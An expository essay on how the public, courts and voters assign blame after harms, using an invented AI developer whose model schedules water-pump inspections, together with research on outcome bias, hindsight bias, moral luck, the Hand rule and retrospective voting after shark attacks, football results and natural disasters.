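# How publics assign blame to AI developers after incidents they did not cause

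## How cause, negligence and bad luck are told apart

The public sometimes blames companies that build AI systems for accidents and disasters that occur near their products. In some cases the company was careless, in others it took sensible precautions and the harm happened anyway, and in others its system played no part. People usually hear about the harm long before anyone knows which of these happened. Psychologists, lawyers and political scientists have long studied how people assign blame, and their work bears on whether the public blames AI companies for being careless or for being unlucky. This matters for safety because a company that expects blame however careful it is may spend its money on its reputation rather than on precautions.

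The developer is the company that builds an AI system, the deployer is the organisation that offers it to others or puts it to use, and the user is the person who operates it.

Suppose a developer called Halden sells a language model to a town's water company, which uses it to plan inspections of pumps and pipes. One weekend the tap water makes four hundred people ill. By Monday the newspapers have reported that "an AI" plans the inspections, and Halden's name is in the headlines. Many residents are already sure that Halden is to blame, although nobody outside the two companies knows whether the model left a faulty pump off the schedule or how well Halden tested the model before selling it.

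### Cause, fault and blame

Lawyers call an act a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Halden's model was a but-for cause of the illness if a correct schedule would have sent an engineer to the faulty pump in time. This judgement is made in hindsight. *Causation and Foreseeability*, a survey of the economics of accident law, distinguishes it from prospective causation, in which an act raises the chance of a harm that may or may not follow. Selling a badly tested model raises the chance of a missed pump in every town that buys it, but nobody falls ill in most of those towns, so a developer can be careless for years without causing any harm.

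Negligence is a failure to take precautions that a reasonable party would have taken given what could be known beforehand. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) explain in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* that the injured party in an American court has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused actual damage. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who had members of the public act as jurors in cases about generative AI, reduced this to three tests: whether a party taking reasonable care would have acted differently, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the party could have foreseen it.

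Under strict liability, a party pays for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. An old argument for the rule is that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost over all its customers. Nguyen and colleagues trace this argument to a California judge's 1944 opinion. The rule also changes what companies spend on precautions. In the European Union, strict liability covers AI products released on or after 9 December 2026, while no American jurisdiction has enacted such a rule for AI. Strict liability still requires a cause, so no version of it would make Halden pay for an illness that its model did not contribute to.

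Misattributed blame is blame placed on a party that neither caused the harm nor was negligent about it. If Halden tested its model thoroughly and the model still missed the pump, Halden caused the illness without negligence. Angry residents may be treating it harshly, but their blame is not misattributed. The opposite error, in which a negligent developer escapes blame, attracts fewer complaints. It happens when a developer skips its tests and the public never connects it with the harm that follows, or when no harm follows and nobody checks.

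### How much care is reasonable

Courts and economists often put reasonable care as a comparison of costs. Judge Learned Hand gave it in algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the injury and L the size of the loss. A party that leaves the precaution out is negligent if

B < P × L.

Suppose Halden could run an extra round of tests for $1 million, and a poisoned water supply would do $50 million of harm. If the tests cut the chance of that harm by 4 percentage points, they save 0.04 × $50 million, or $2 million, on average. That is twice what they cost, so leaving them out is negligent. If they cut the chance of the same harm by only 1 point, they save $0.5 million on average, and a reasonable developer may leave them out. If the water were then poisoned, the developer would have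 been unlucky but, under the formula, not negligent.

The example uses the *reduction* in risk, which is how economists now state the rule. Feldman and Kim (2002) point out in *The Hand Rule And United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that P in Hand's own version, read literally, is the whole probability of the injury. If the initial risk is 10 per cent, P × L is $5 million, so a $1 million precaution seems compulsory even if it would lower the risk only to 9 per cent. This reading makes developers negligent for leaving out precautions that would hardly have helped.

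Either way, every quantity in the formula refers to the time before the harm. Jurors have to estimate what P was then, knowing that the injury has since happened.

### Incidents that a developer did not cause

Halden's trouble that weekend could have had several causes. Perhaps heavy rain washed farm waste into the reservoir, and no pump inspection would have made a difference. In that case, the AI played no part, and Halden is involved only because the water company happened to be a customer.

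In another version of the case, the model put the faulty pump at the top of its list, but a manager at the water company cancelled the visit to save overtime. The AI was involved, but the manager's decision was the cause. Such cases are seldom clear-cut. If managers at other water companies had been cancelling visits for months, a reasonable developer might have foreseen it and built in an alarm, which raises the question of whether Halden was negligent. Developer and deployer are often companies that can agree by contract who bears which risk, as Nguyen and colleagues note, but such a contract does not determine whom the residents blame.

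Suppose instead that the poisoned town was a different one, two hundred miles away, whose water company uses a rival's model. Halden's customers still cancel their contracts, even though another firm caused the harm. Reputation spillover is the loss of trust one firm suffers because of another firm's accident.

Another possible case looks similar from the outside. Halden tested the model on ten years of the town's records, but a sensor then failed in a way that no engineer had seen before, and the model left the pump off the schedule. Halden had bad luck, but its model was still a cause. People who say that a developer "wasn't at fault" often confuse this case with those of the farm waste and the cancelled visit. A strict liability rule would make Halden pay here and in none of the other cases.

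### How people get from harm to blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) gives the most detailed account of how people ordinarily reason about blame, called the Path Model. In this model, a person first notices that an event has broken a norm, then looks for an agent who caused it. If there is none, the person may be angry or sad but has no one to blame. If there is one, the person asks whether the agent acted intentionally. The amount of blame for an intentional act depends on the agent's reasons. For an unintentional act, it depends on whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so, which includes being able to foresee it.

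Malle and colleagues also hold that blame needs warrant, because blaming can do real damage and other people expect grounds that they can check. Saying "They are to blame, but I can't tell you why" is therefore less acceptable than saying "I'm just angry at them." If that is right, blame for Halden ought to lessen once people know that rain washed the waste in.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the Path Model on four invented AI accidents with 199 American participants. Each participant answered yes-or-no questions about cause, obligation and capacity, then divided 100 per cent of the fault among the parties. When two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally but differed in obligation or capacity, the party with more obligation or capacity received at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of comparisons, compared with about 58 per cent if the shares were shuffled at random.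 The model was much worse at predicting equal fault. Parties with identical answers received shares within ten points of each other only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent at random. The model's criteria therefore predict the ranking of parties fairly well, but something else also affects how much fault each one receives.

### Two ways to catch luck at work

Two comparisons can show how luck and negligence each affect blame. In the first, people read about two developers who took the same precautions, only one of whom had an accident. Any difference in blame is a response to luck. In the second, both developers have the same accident, but only one of them skipped safety testing. If people blame them equally, they are not responding to negligence. Blame may respond to luck, care, both or neither. If it responds to both, the sizes of the two effects matter more than the fact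 that they exist.

Vignette experiments can isolate how cause, negligence and luck each affect blame by asking people to judge short invented stories that differ in one detail. Real events can't be rerun with one detail changed, so researchers look for natural comparisons. Political scientists, for example, have studied how voters respond to misfortunes that no government could have prevented.

### Judging a decision by its result

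The first test needs a story that tells the person judging everything the decision-maker knew. Otherwise a bad result might be evidence about the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988) designed the experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* to meet this requirement. In one story, a physician decides on a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. The man lives in one version and dies in the other. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated fifteen such cases from 3 (clearly correct, the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). They were told to judge the quality of the thinking.

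Students rated the decision to operate on the man's heart 0.85 on average when he lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average when the decision succeeded. This is outcome bias, which means judging a decision worse because it turned out badly, even though what was known at the time was the same. Of the last eight students to take part, seven said outcomes should not count and one was unsure, but the seven as a group still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the failures lower.

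In a later experiment in the same paper, students preferred a lucky chooser to one who chose better. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was drawing cards for them both, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and the mix in the other was unknown. In one version, the classmate draws from the unknown deck, wins, and then switches to the half-red deck. This is slightly foolish, since drawing a red card is a reason to expect more red cards from the unknown deck. In another version, the classmate draws from the unknown deck, loses, and sensibly switches. After the win, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. After the loss, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

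Twenty students is a tiny sample, and each saw both versions of every story, though well apart in the sequence. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The effects were larger than the original ones, with a Cohen's d between 0.77 and 1.1. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

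Outcome bias affects judgments even when the judge accepts the stated odds. Hindsight bias, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975, is the tendency to think an event was more foreseeable than it was, once it is known to have happened. It inflates the judge's estimate of the odds, which are the P in Hand's formula.

Kamin and Rachlinski tested how knowing that an accident happened affects judgments of negligence. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ an operator through the winter to raise the bridge if ice and debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost about $1 million. Under Hand's formula, the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent, and the instructions told participants this threshold. One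 group heard the evidence as a planning hearing before any flood. The rest heard the same witnesses in a trial, after the city had hired nobody and the river had flooded a bakery.

In the planning hearing, 6 of 25 participants (24 per cent) wanted the city to hire an operator. In the trial, 29 of 51 (57 per cent) found that the city should have hired one. The judge warned half of the trial participants about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events might have gone. The warning made little difference, as 56 per cent of those who heard it found the city liable, compared with 58 per cent of those who did not.

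People may go to a trial, unlike a planning meeting, expecting to find a culprit. The experiment also doesn't establish which group judged the odds correctly. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred, so some of the error could be the planners'. Whichever group was right, a developer who skips a precaution that three in four people think wasteful beforehand can look negligent to a majority afterwards.

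### What changes when people see both cases

Kneer and Machery (2019) argue in *No luck for moral luck* that most people do not punish bad luck when they can compare an unlucky case with a lucky one, despite what the results above suggest. In their main story, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes to answer the telephone. In one version she returns to find him drowned, and in the other he is standing where she left him. When each participant read only one version, the unlucky mother received more blame (d = 0.39) and more punishment (d = 0.79). When 95 participants read both versions, 87 per cent blamed the two mothers equally and 64 per cent assigned them the same punishment.

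A second story is closer to a developer's position. A toymaker buys paint from a supplier that has had trouble with lead, and does not test it. In one ending the paint is clean, and in the other it contains lead and three children die. Of 320 people who saw both endings, 83 per cent blamed the toymaker equally in each, and 55 per cent would have given the same punishment.

Kneer and Machery also studied people who saw only one ending. Those who read of the drowning thought the danger had been greater, putting the chance of an accident at 59 per cent on average, against 47 per cent among those who read of the safe return. They so agreed more strongly that the mother *should* have known about the danger, though they did not think she *had* known more about it. In the toymaker story, these judgments of probability and negligence accounted for the outcome's whole effect on blame, but the outcome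 still affected punishment directly.

Putting two cases side by side may nudge people into consistency and reveal little about how they really judge. Baron and Hershey saw something similar, as many of their students remembered an earlier answer and repeated it. But the side-by-side answers agree with what most people say when asked about the principle in general, and people's judgments about punishment still depended on the outcome when they compared cases this way. Kneer and Machery point out a more serious limit, which is that people in ordinary life usually see only one case. Residents of the poisoned town never read about the other town, where Halden's equally well-tested model was running and nothing happened.

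Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, looked for ways to reduce outcome effects in people who see only one case. Their ten preregistered experiments, with 2,043 participants, used stories about a strawberry farmer who spends her flood-barrier money on the workers' kitchens and a driver who speeds through a crossing. In the farm story, either the river stays low or a flood drowns a worker and his two children. The table shows how much the bad ending affected judgments of the farmer, measured as Cohen's d.

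| What participants saw | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| One ending | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| One ending, after first estimating the flood risk | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| One ending, with the other described as a possibility | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| One ending, and an expert who puts the risk at 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Both endings side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Having people commit to an estimate beforehand did little. Describing the other ending helped more, and the expert's figure removed the difference in perceived negligence, or at least made it too small to detect. But more than half of the participants who had just heard the expert put the risk at 5 per cent gave a higher estimate themselves, and the unlucky farmer still received some extra blame under every remedy in this story. The role of the person judging may not matter much either. In *Do You Feel the Same?*, Frisch, Kneer and colleagues (2020) assigned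 950 people to imagine themselves as perpetrator, victim or bystander, and found very similar outcome effects in all three roles.

### When a bad outcome is fair evidence of carelessness

In all these experiments, participants could read what the decision-maker had done. The public can rarely do that with an AI developer, because it does not see the tests or internal warnings, and the developer has a strong incentive to describe them favorably. Baron and Hershey noted that judging by results can be appropriate in such conditions. When people know only the outcome, it is reasonable to suspect that a disaster came from a bad decision, especially when decision-makers have a motive to mislead.

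The inference can be strong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all developers are careful and half careless, and that in a given year a careful one has a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious incident and a careless one 4 per cent. Four in five of the developers that cause an incident will then be careless. Someone who knows nothing else about Halden and learns that its model caused the illness should raise the probability that it was careless from 50 to 80 per cent. A year without an incident is only weak evidence of care, lowering the probability of carelessness from 50 to 49 per cent. The inference also depends on how common carelessness is. If only one developer in ten is careless, an incident raises the probability from 10 to 31 per cent, so the developer was still probably careful.

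People seem to infer carelessness from harm. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, call this "backwards inference", from the outcome to the agent's mind. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, think it explains most of what looks like blame for bad luck, because participants in the usual experiment aren't told how careful the agent was. They varied both care and outcome in a story about a householder who kills a suspected intruder. Blame depended substantially on how negligent participants thought he was, and the outcome affected blame mainly by changing that impression. Participants usually punished him heavily only when he seemed negligent *and* the result was bad. Nobes and Martin (2022), in *They should have known better*, found the same pattern for a driver. They also found that people who were told nothing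 about how careful a harm-doer had been rated her just as negligent as did people who had read that she was careless.

The psychologist Mark Alicke has argued instead that people first blame someone in reaction to the harm, then find negligence to justify it. It is hard to tell from ratings collected in one sitting which comes first. The expert in the strawberry-farm story helps somewhat. A stated risk of 5 per cent cut the effect on blame by nearly half, though it has no bearing on how upset anyone is about three deaths. At least that part of the effect, then, seems to come from beliefs about risk.

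The same arithmetic can be used to work out when harm is evidence of carelessness. Once an inquiry has established what tests Halden ran, the outcome is no further evidence about its care, and anyone who still judges the company more harshly because of it is showing outcome bias. If the model had no part in the illness, the illness isn't evidence of carelessness either, because rain washes farm waste into reservoirs just as often in towns that buy from careful developers as in towns that buy from careless ones. When two developers train their models in much the same way, a failure of one is some evidence about the other, so a customer who asks Halden hard questions after a rival's accident is being sensible.

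## Whether voters punish governments for shark attacks, droughts and football results

Most of the evidence on how people outside the laboratory assign blame for uncontrollable events comes from elections. Retrospective voting means voting for or against incumbents according to how things went under them. *Voting intentions during the later stage of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a 2026 study of South Korea, describes the theory, in which voters judge a government's competence by its performance and replace it if it performs badly, which gives governments a reason to perform well.

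Elections suit this research because officials have recorded results by locality since the nineteenth century. Droughts and tornadoes hit some counties and not their neighbours, regardless of who is in office, so researchers can compare how the two groups vote. *Do Natural Disasters Affect Voting Behavior?*, a 2018 study of floods in Croatia, cites a comparison of 156 countries over 35 years in which floods, earthquakes and windstorms made a change of government more likely. It also cites a study of India in which governing coalitions lost 3.25 percentage points of the vote when rainfall was one standard deviation from the ideal (roughly the variation of an ordinary year).

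An older and larger literature, with hundreds of studies since the 1930s, has found that incumbents lose votes when incomes fall. Many scholars have taken this as a sign that voters are rational. The political scientists Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, object that voting this way would be rational only if voters responded to the part of the economy that the government controls and ignored the rest. Their thesis, blind retrospection, is that voters punish incumbents for bad times without asking whether the incumbents could have prevented them. An ordinary recession can't show whether this thesis is right, because it mixes bad policy with bad luck. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they therefore studied misfortunes that no president could have prevented.

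### The New Jersey shore in 1916

In July 1916 sharks killed four people in New Jersey, two off beach towns and two in a river at Matawan. Most scientists had believed that sharks did not attack people unprovoked, and newspapers in the United States and abroad carried the story. Holidaymakers stayed away, leaving three-quarters of resort rooms empty at the height of the season. President Woodrow Wilson, a former governor of the state, was nearby with members of his administration and was seeking re-election that November. Critics blamed him for not solving the problem.

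Achen and Bartels compared the vote in the four counties of the Jersey Shore (Atlantic, Cape May, Monmouth and Ocean) with the vote in the rest of the state. They left out Essex County, where the local Democratic boss had worked against Wilson in 1912, so that 20 counties remained. They also allowed for Wilson's earlier popularity in each county and for the "machine" counties, populous places with many immigrants where Democratic party organisations had turned against him by 1916. Their fitted equation, in percentage points, was

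The equation estimates Wilson's 1916 vote share in a county as 0.947 times his 1912 share, plus 4.54 percentage points. The estimate is 5.66 points lower for machine counties and 3.23 points lower for Shore counties.

For a county where Wilson won 45 per cent of the vote in 1912, the equation predicts 47.2 per cent in 1916 if the county was neither on the Shore nor run by a political machine, and 43.9 per cent if it was on the Shore. Achen and Bartels attribute the gap of about 3 points to the sharks. By a standard significance test, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1 per cent of the time.

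They then compared towns within Ocean County, where the beach towns lie on two thin strips of land a few miles from similar towns on the mainland. The two groups had voted much alike in 1912, but in 1916 the beach towns swung against Wilson by about 10 points more than the mainland towns.

Shark attacks seldom affect people's livelihoods, so the book also examined whether voters punished incumbents for droughts and wet spells throughout the twentieth century. Voters usually did, though the effect varied considerably between elections. Achen and Bartels found no electoral penalty for plagues of locusts or for the 1918 influenza pandemic, even though the pandemic killed far more Americans than shark attacks have.

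### Every fatal attack since 1872

If voters blame presidents for shark attacks, presidents should have lost votes after other attacks too. Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, collected all 97 fatal attacks recorded in the United States between 1872 and 2012, along with county results for every presidential election in that period. They compared the change in the vote in counties that had an attack with the change in other counties of the same state. The president's party did 0.5 points worse on average in counties that had an attack, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

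They ran ten versions of this test, some of which counted only attacks in an election year or treated a state's whole coast as affected. None showed an effect of more than 1 point, and in four the incumbent's party did slightly better after an attack. One of the ten results was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5 per cent of the time. But ten independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one such result. All ten versions ruled out an average loss of more than 2.2 points.

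Fowler and Hall then returned to New Jersey and varied the choices behind the original estimate one at a time.

| How the 1916 comparison is set up | Effect on Wilson's share (points) | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Achen and Bartels's own choices | −3.2 | Yes |
| Essex County put back in | −3.4 | Yes |
| Only the two counties that had attacks count as affected | −2.8 | No |
| All coastal counties count as affected | −2.1 | No |
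| No allowance for machine counties | −2.3 | No |
| Machine counties taken from a list for the 1960s | −2.1 | No |

Combining such choices in every possible way, with the option of dropping any one county, gave 396 estimates. Of these, 74 per cent were not statistically significant, and 91 per cent showed a smaller loss than the original estimate.

The result for the towns was more fragile. Achen and Bartels had left out one beach town, Seaside Park, saying it had split in two between the elections, but Fowler and Hall found that its legal boundaries had not changed. When they included it and weighted each town by its number of votes, the beach effect in Ocean County fell from 12.8 points to 5.6. When they extended the comparison to 67 towns across all four Shore counties, the beach towns moved 0.4 points *towards* Wilson relative to their neighbours. His vote share also rose in both Matawan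 municipalities, where two of the four victims had died.

Fowler and Hall's most damaging test was a placebo test, which applies a method where the supposed cause is absent to see how often it finds an effect anyway. They compared coastal with inland counties in 593 state-level presidential election results, none of which followed a recent fatal shark attack. A sound method should find a significant difference about 5 per cent of the time, but this one did so 27 per cent of the time. The difference was at least as large as the one in New Jersey in 32 per cent of cases, which is therefore the estimated chance of seeing such a gap without a shark attack.

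### Local history against statistics

Achen and Bartels conceded almost nothing in their published reply. They wrote that they had never claimed ordinary shark attacks affect elections. The 1916 attacks mattered because they ruined a season's trade and because people publicly blamed the president. Achen and Bartels suspected that very few of the other 96 attacks met both conditions. Voters spared incumbents over locusts and influenza because nobody had publicly blamed the government for those disasters either.

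Fowler and Hall had already objected to how the book treats locusts and influenza. The book criticises voters for reacting to sharks and droughts, but also for *not* reacting to locusts and influenza, because it holds that a rational electorate could have held its leaders responsible for those. If both reactions count against voters, no result could count in their favour. It is plausible that politicians lose votes over a misfortune only when somebody accuses them. But this condition also makes the thesis hard to refute, because a critic who finds no effect may have picked a disaster for which nobody accused the government.

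Achen and Bartels' reply is better on local history. Counting every coastal county as a beach county wrongly includes Hudson County, whose waterfront was docks and warehouses. A list of party machines from the 1960s is also a poor guide to where machines existed in 1916. When Achen and Bartels controlled for immigrant and urban voters in several other ways, the estimated vote loss stayed between 2.8 and 3.7 points.

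They also went to the state archives to find out where the residents of Seaside Heights, a new settlement beside Seaside Park, had voted in 1912. The settlement officially belonged to a mainland township, but the township's only polling place was more than 11 miles away by two separate railway connections, and no road bridge opened until 1914. The residents collected their post and sent their children to school in Seaside Park. In 1913, when Seaside Heights became a borough with its own poll, the Democratic share in Seaside Park rose by 10 points while the county's share barely moved, as would happen if a group of mostly Republican voters had just left the count. Achen and Bartels were probably right to leave the town out. Even so, Seaside Park had only 90 voters in 1916, and an estimate that halves or doubles depending on how one such town is treated is weak evidence.

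The reply is weaker on the 67 towns. Achen and Bartels question how their critics classified towns in the other three counties but give no estimate of their own. They answer the placebo tests by arguing that coastal counties differ from inland ones for familiar political reasons, and that a critic should name the reason that applied in New Jersey in 1916. They have a point, because the placebo regressions did not account for local politics and would therefore produce more false positives than a careful model. But the four Shore counties are neighbours that depend on the same trade, so anything else that moved coastal voters that year would have moved all four together. Statistically, they are closer to one observation than to four. Wilson probably did worse on the Shore than his earlier vote there would suggest, but a single election cannot show that sharks were the reason.

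*Beaches or Boarding?* (2026), an article in *American Politics Research*, continues the debate over the shark attacks and the tourist trade. In Achen and Bartels's defense, their critics did not address the drought study, and droughts harm many more voters than sharks do.

### Football results before an election

Droughts and shark attacks cost people money, and a government might do something about either. College football results have no such connection with government, so voters would be much harder to excuse for letting them affect their votes. Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Hyunjung Mo reported such an effect in 2010, after matching the results of 62 major college teams with elections for president, governor and senator between 1964 and 2008, a data set that The New Republic's *How Football Explains The World* describes. A win in the ten days before the election gave the incumbent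 an extra 1.61 percentage points of the vote, and the effect was larger for teams with stronger support. The proposed explanation is that people who feel good about their team feel better about things in general, including whoever is in office.

The same researchers tested this explanation in a survey during a college basketball tournament. Barack Obama's approval rating rose among people whose teams had won, but not in a group that had read a list of the results before giving their opinion of him (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2010). Once people had the games in mind, they seemed able to separate their feelings about the team from those about Obama.

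Fowler and Montagnes (2015) argued that the apparent effect of college football on elections was most likely a false positive, produced by chance. They tested what else should be true if mood affected votes. For example, some counties vote in the same year on whether to re-elect a Democratic governor and a Republican senator. A good mood should help both incumbents, whereas a chance swing towards one party would help one and hurt the other. They found no football effect in such cases. The other predictions also failed, as they explained on the politics site Good Authority. The effect was larger in counties where people cared less about college football, and it was just as large when the incumbent was not running. It was also as large elsewhere in the state as in the team's home county. Professional football, which is more popular, had no effect.

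Malhotra told the Associated Press (2015) that these tests could not show the result to be a fluke, only that the effect does not appear in every circumstance. That is true of each test taken alone. For instance, voters' mood might also affect how they judge a party whose incumbent is retiring. But an effect that is stronger among people with less interest in the game is hard to reconcile with the game having caused it.

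Malhotra and Mo later joined Matthew Graham and Gregory Huber in repeating three of the best-known studies using open-science methods, which are meant to stop researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the results. *Irrelevant Events and Voting Behavior* covers college football, tornadoes, and the droughts and floods studied by Achen and Bartels. The football estimates mostly pointed in the expected direction but were weaker than the original ones. In *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?*, the team accepted that the evidence for effects of irrelevant events is weaker than earlier research had suggested, but argued that its critics overstated this weakness.

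The remaining dispute is about what a weaker result means when most of the data are old. Suppose the true effect is zero, but the original study found an effect of 1.6 points and supplies four-fifths of an enlarged data set. If the new data show no effect, the pooled estimate will still be about 1.3 points. A fluke would therefore produce a result that is "somewhat weaker, same direction". Fowler made a similar case in *Update on estimates of effects of college football games on election outcomes* (2022), a post on a statistics blog. In the simulations he reported, the new football results looked like those expected after a false positive and were much too weak for a real effect of the original size. Graham and his colleagues answered that the critics had defined the new years incorrectly, and that it is wrong to prefer the new data to the full record.

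Evidence from Ireland favours the sceptics. Müller and Kneafsey (2021), in *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, compared Gaelic football and hurling results with Irish general elections from 1922 to 2020 and local elections from 1942 to 2019, and found that match results did not swing the vote. On the politics blog The Loop, they suggest that Irish voters rely less on mood because they know a lot about politics and often meet their politicians. That may limit how far the finding applies to other countries. Still, the claim that sport moves elections rests mainly on one American data set, and adding more data to that set has not strengthened the claim.

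### Why a reasonable voter may react to a flood

There is better evidence that droughts, tornadoes and floods affect elections, but the effect may not show that voters are unreasonable. Achen and Bartels concluded from it that voters have little ability to judge credit and blame. In *Learning about Voter Rationality*, first circulated in 2015, Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg accept the effect but dispute that conclusion. They argue that a shock should change incumbents' electoral fortunes even if every voter is rational, because it lets voters learn something they could not have learned in quiet times.

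Suppose voters in a town think their mayor is 60 per cent likely to be competent and the challenger 50 per cent likely. The mayor maintains the levees, which hold in 80 per cent of floods under a competent mayor and 30 per cent under an incompetent one. Voters can't inspect the levees, and they vote for whichever candidate they think is more likely to be competent.

In a dry year they learn nothing about the levees, so they re-elect the mayor, by 60 per cent to 50. Now suppose that the river rises and the levees fail. Bayes's rule gives the new probability that the mayor is competent by taking the chance of a competent mayor whose levees fail and dividing it by the chance of any mayor whose levees fail:

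(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.12 ÷ 0.40 = 0.30.

The mayor now looks worse than the challenger and loses. If the levees had held, the same rule would have raised the probability to 0.48 ÷ 0.60, or 80 per cent, and the mayor would have won.

If the river floods, the levees have a 40 per cent chance of failing, and the mayor will lose the election if they do. A flood therefore cuts the mayor's chance of re-election from 100 to 60 per cent, although no voter blames anyone for the rain. Voters' confidence in the mayor, which starts at 60 per cent, would fall to 30 if the levees failed and rise to 80 if they held, so on average it stays the same. The flood still hurts the mayor because it tests a candidate who would have won without it.

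A flood improves the chances of a mayor who is behind. If voters initially think the mayor is only 40 per cent likely to be competent, the challenger always wins when there is no flood. When there is a flood, the levees hold half the time, which raises voters' estimate to 0.32 ÷ 0.50, or 64 per cent, and the mayor wins. A researcher who compared flooded towns with dry ones would find that floods hurt incumbents wherever most incumbents start ahead, and might mistake this for blind retrospection.

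Simple confusion can produce a similar pattern. The economist Chris Blattman, discussing the evidence on Indian rainfall, points out that voters find it hard to tell a government's performance from bad luck. A farmer whose income has fallen may not know how much of the loss was due to the weather and how much to farm policy. Voting against the government is then a reasonable response to weak evidence, even if the weather caused the whole loss.

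These arguments work well for floods, because governments maintain levees, but badly for shark attacks. A president has no comparable responsibility for the sea, and voters in New Jersey could have learned little about Wilson from the attacks beyond how quickly his administration responded. *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, a Journal of Politics blog post by critics of the football study, acknowledges that the arguments don't work for football at all. If a lost game really did reduce a senator's vote, it would be hard to call the voters reasonable. But the evidence is weakest for sharks and football, the cases that would show blind retrospection most clearly. For disasters whose effect on votes is more believable, researchers have to know how well the government prepared and responded before they can call the voters' reaction blind.

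### From voters to customers, regulators and courts

An accident can test a company's precautions as a flood tests levees. In the version of the Halden story with the failed sensor, the model's response depended partly on how Halden had built it, so townspeople who know only that the model failed can reasonably think less of the company. In the version with the farm waste, blaming Halden would be more like punishing a senator for a football result. The voting studies give little reason to think that people commonly punish someone for an event that has no connection to them.

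A headline can connect a misfortune to someone who did not cause it. According to Achen and Bartels, incumbents lose votes over a misfortune when somebody publicly blames them for it. An election has only one incumbent to blame, but after an AI incident people have to choose among the developer, the deployer and the user, and they are more likely to blame whichever one is named in the first reports.

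People may also blame a government and still vote for it. In *Being close to an election does not make health more politically relevant*, Acharya, Gerring and Reeves (2021) repeated an earlier COVID-19 survey experiment, which varied what respondents read, with Americans three weeks before the 2020 election. Respondents became more likely to blame the government for letting the virus spread, but support for the incumbent stayed the same. A company that relies only on opinion polls after an incident could overestimate how much the blame will hurt it.

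Blame also has different consequences in business. An American voter usually chooses between two parties on a fixed date, and has to weigh taxes and wars as well as floods in a single vote. Halden's customers can leave over one incident, whenever their contracts allow, and choose among several rivals. But they have more reason than voters to judge correctly, because a water company that drops a good model ends up with a worse one, while one person's angry vote almost never changes who governs.

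The effect sizes do not carry over either. A loss of 3 points can decide a close election, but a company that loses 3 per cent of its customers will usually survive. However, a regulator can take a product off the market with a single decision, whatever most customers think. Regulators and courts can also demand test records that the public never sees, so they have less need to infer carelessness from the harm itself. They still read those records knowing the outcome, as the participants in Kamin and Rachlinski's mock trial did.

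## What voters reward after natural disasters

A flood may last days, but officials respond to it for months. They order evacuations, send soldiers and money, and explain why the levees failed. A voter who turns against a mayor afterwards may be angry about the flood itself, about levees that nobody repaired, or about help that came a week late.

Voters can blame officials for the event, meaning the disaster and the damage it did, or for the response, meaning what officials did once it had struck. Poor preparation falls somewhere between the two, since officials prepare beforehand but voters mostly see the results in the damage. The dispute over shark attacks was almost entirely about blame for the event. Storms and floods allow researchers to study the response as well, because governments record what they spend and when. Like these governments, a company whose product has been in an accident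 can no longer prevent the harm but still has to decide how to respond.

### Money before a disaster and money after it

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether American voters reward presidents for disaster spending. They matched county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of federal spending and of damage from storms, floods, fires and earthquakes. They counted crop-loss payments, grants to families and debris removal as relief, and work done in advance, such as flood barriers, firefighter training and earthquake planning, as preparedness. For each election they added up the figures from the previous three years.

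Counties that flood often receive more money and may also vote differently from drier ones. Healy and Malhotra therefore compared each county with itself at other elections and allowed for national swings. In simplified form, their model was

vote share = county's usual level + national swing + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share,

where vote share is the percentage for the president's party, and damage and spending are logarithms of dollars per person, plus one. Their fullest version put b at 0.454, while a and c were too close to zero to distinguish from it. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained

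0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) = 0.77 percentage points.

That works out to about $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Only payments to individuals gained votes. Relief for whole communities, such as money for clearing debris, had no detectable effect, and neither did preparedness.

The model includes damage and relief separately, so it can distinguish blame for the event from reward for the response better than a study that records only where floods occurred. However, presidents don't distribute relief at random. In the same data, a county received 1.8 per cent more relief for each extra point that the president's party had won there at the previous election. The model controls for that earlier vote, but the result would look much the same if an administration sent money to places where its support was already rising.

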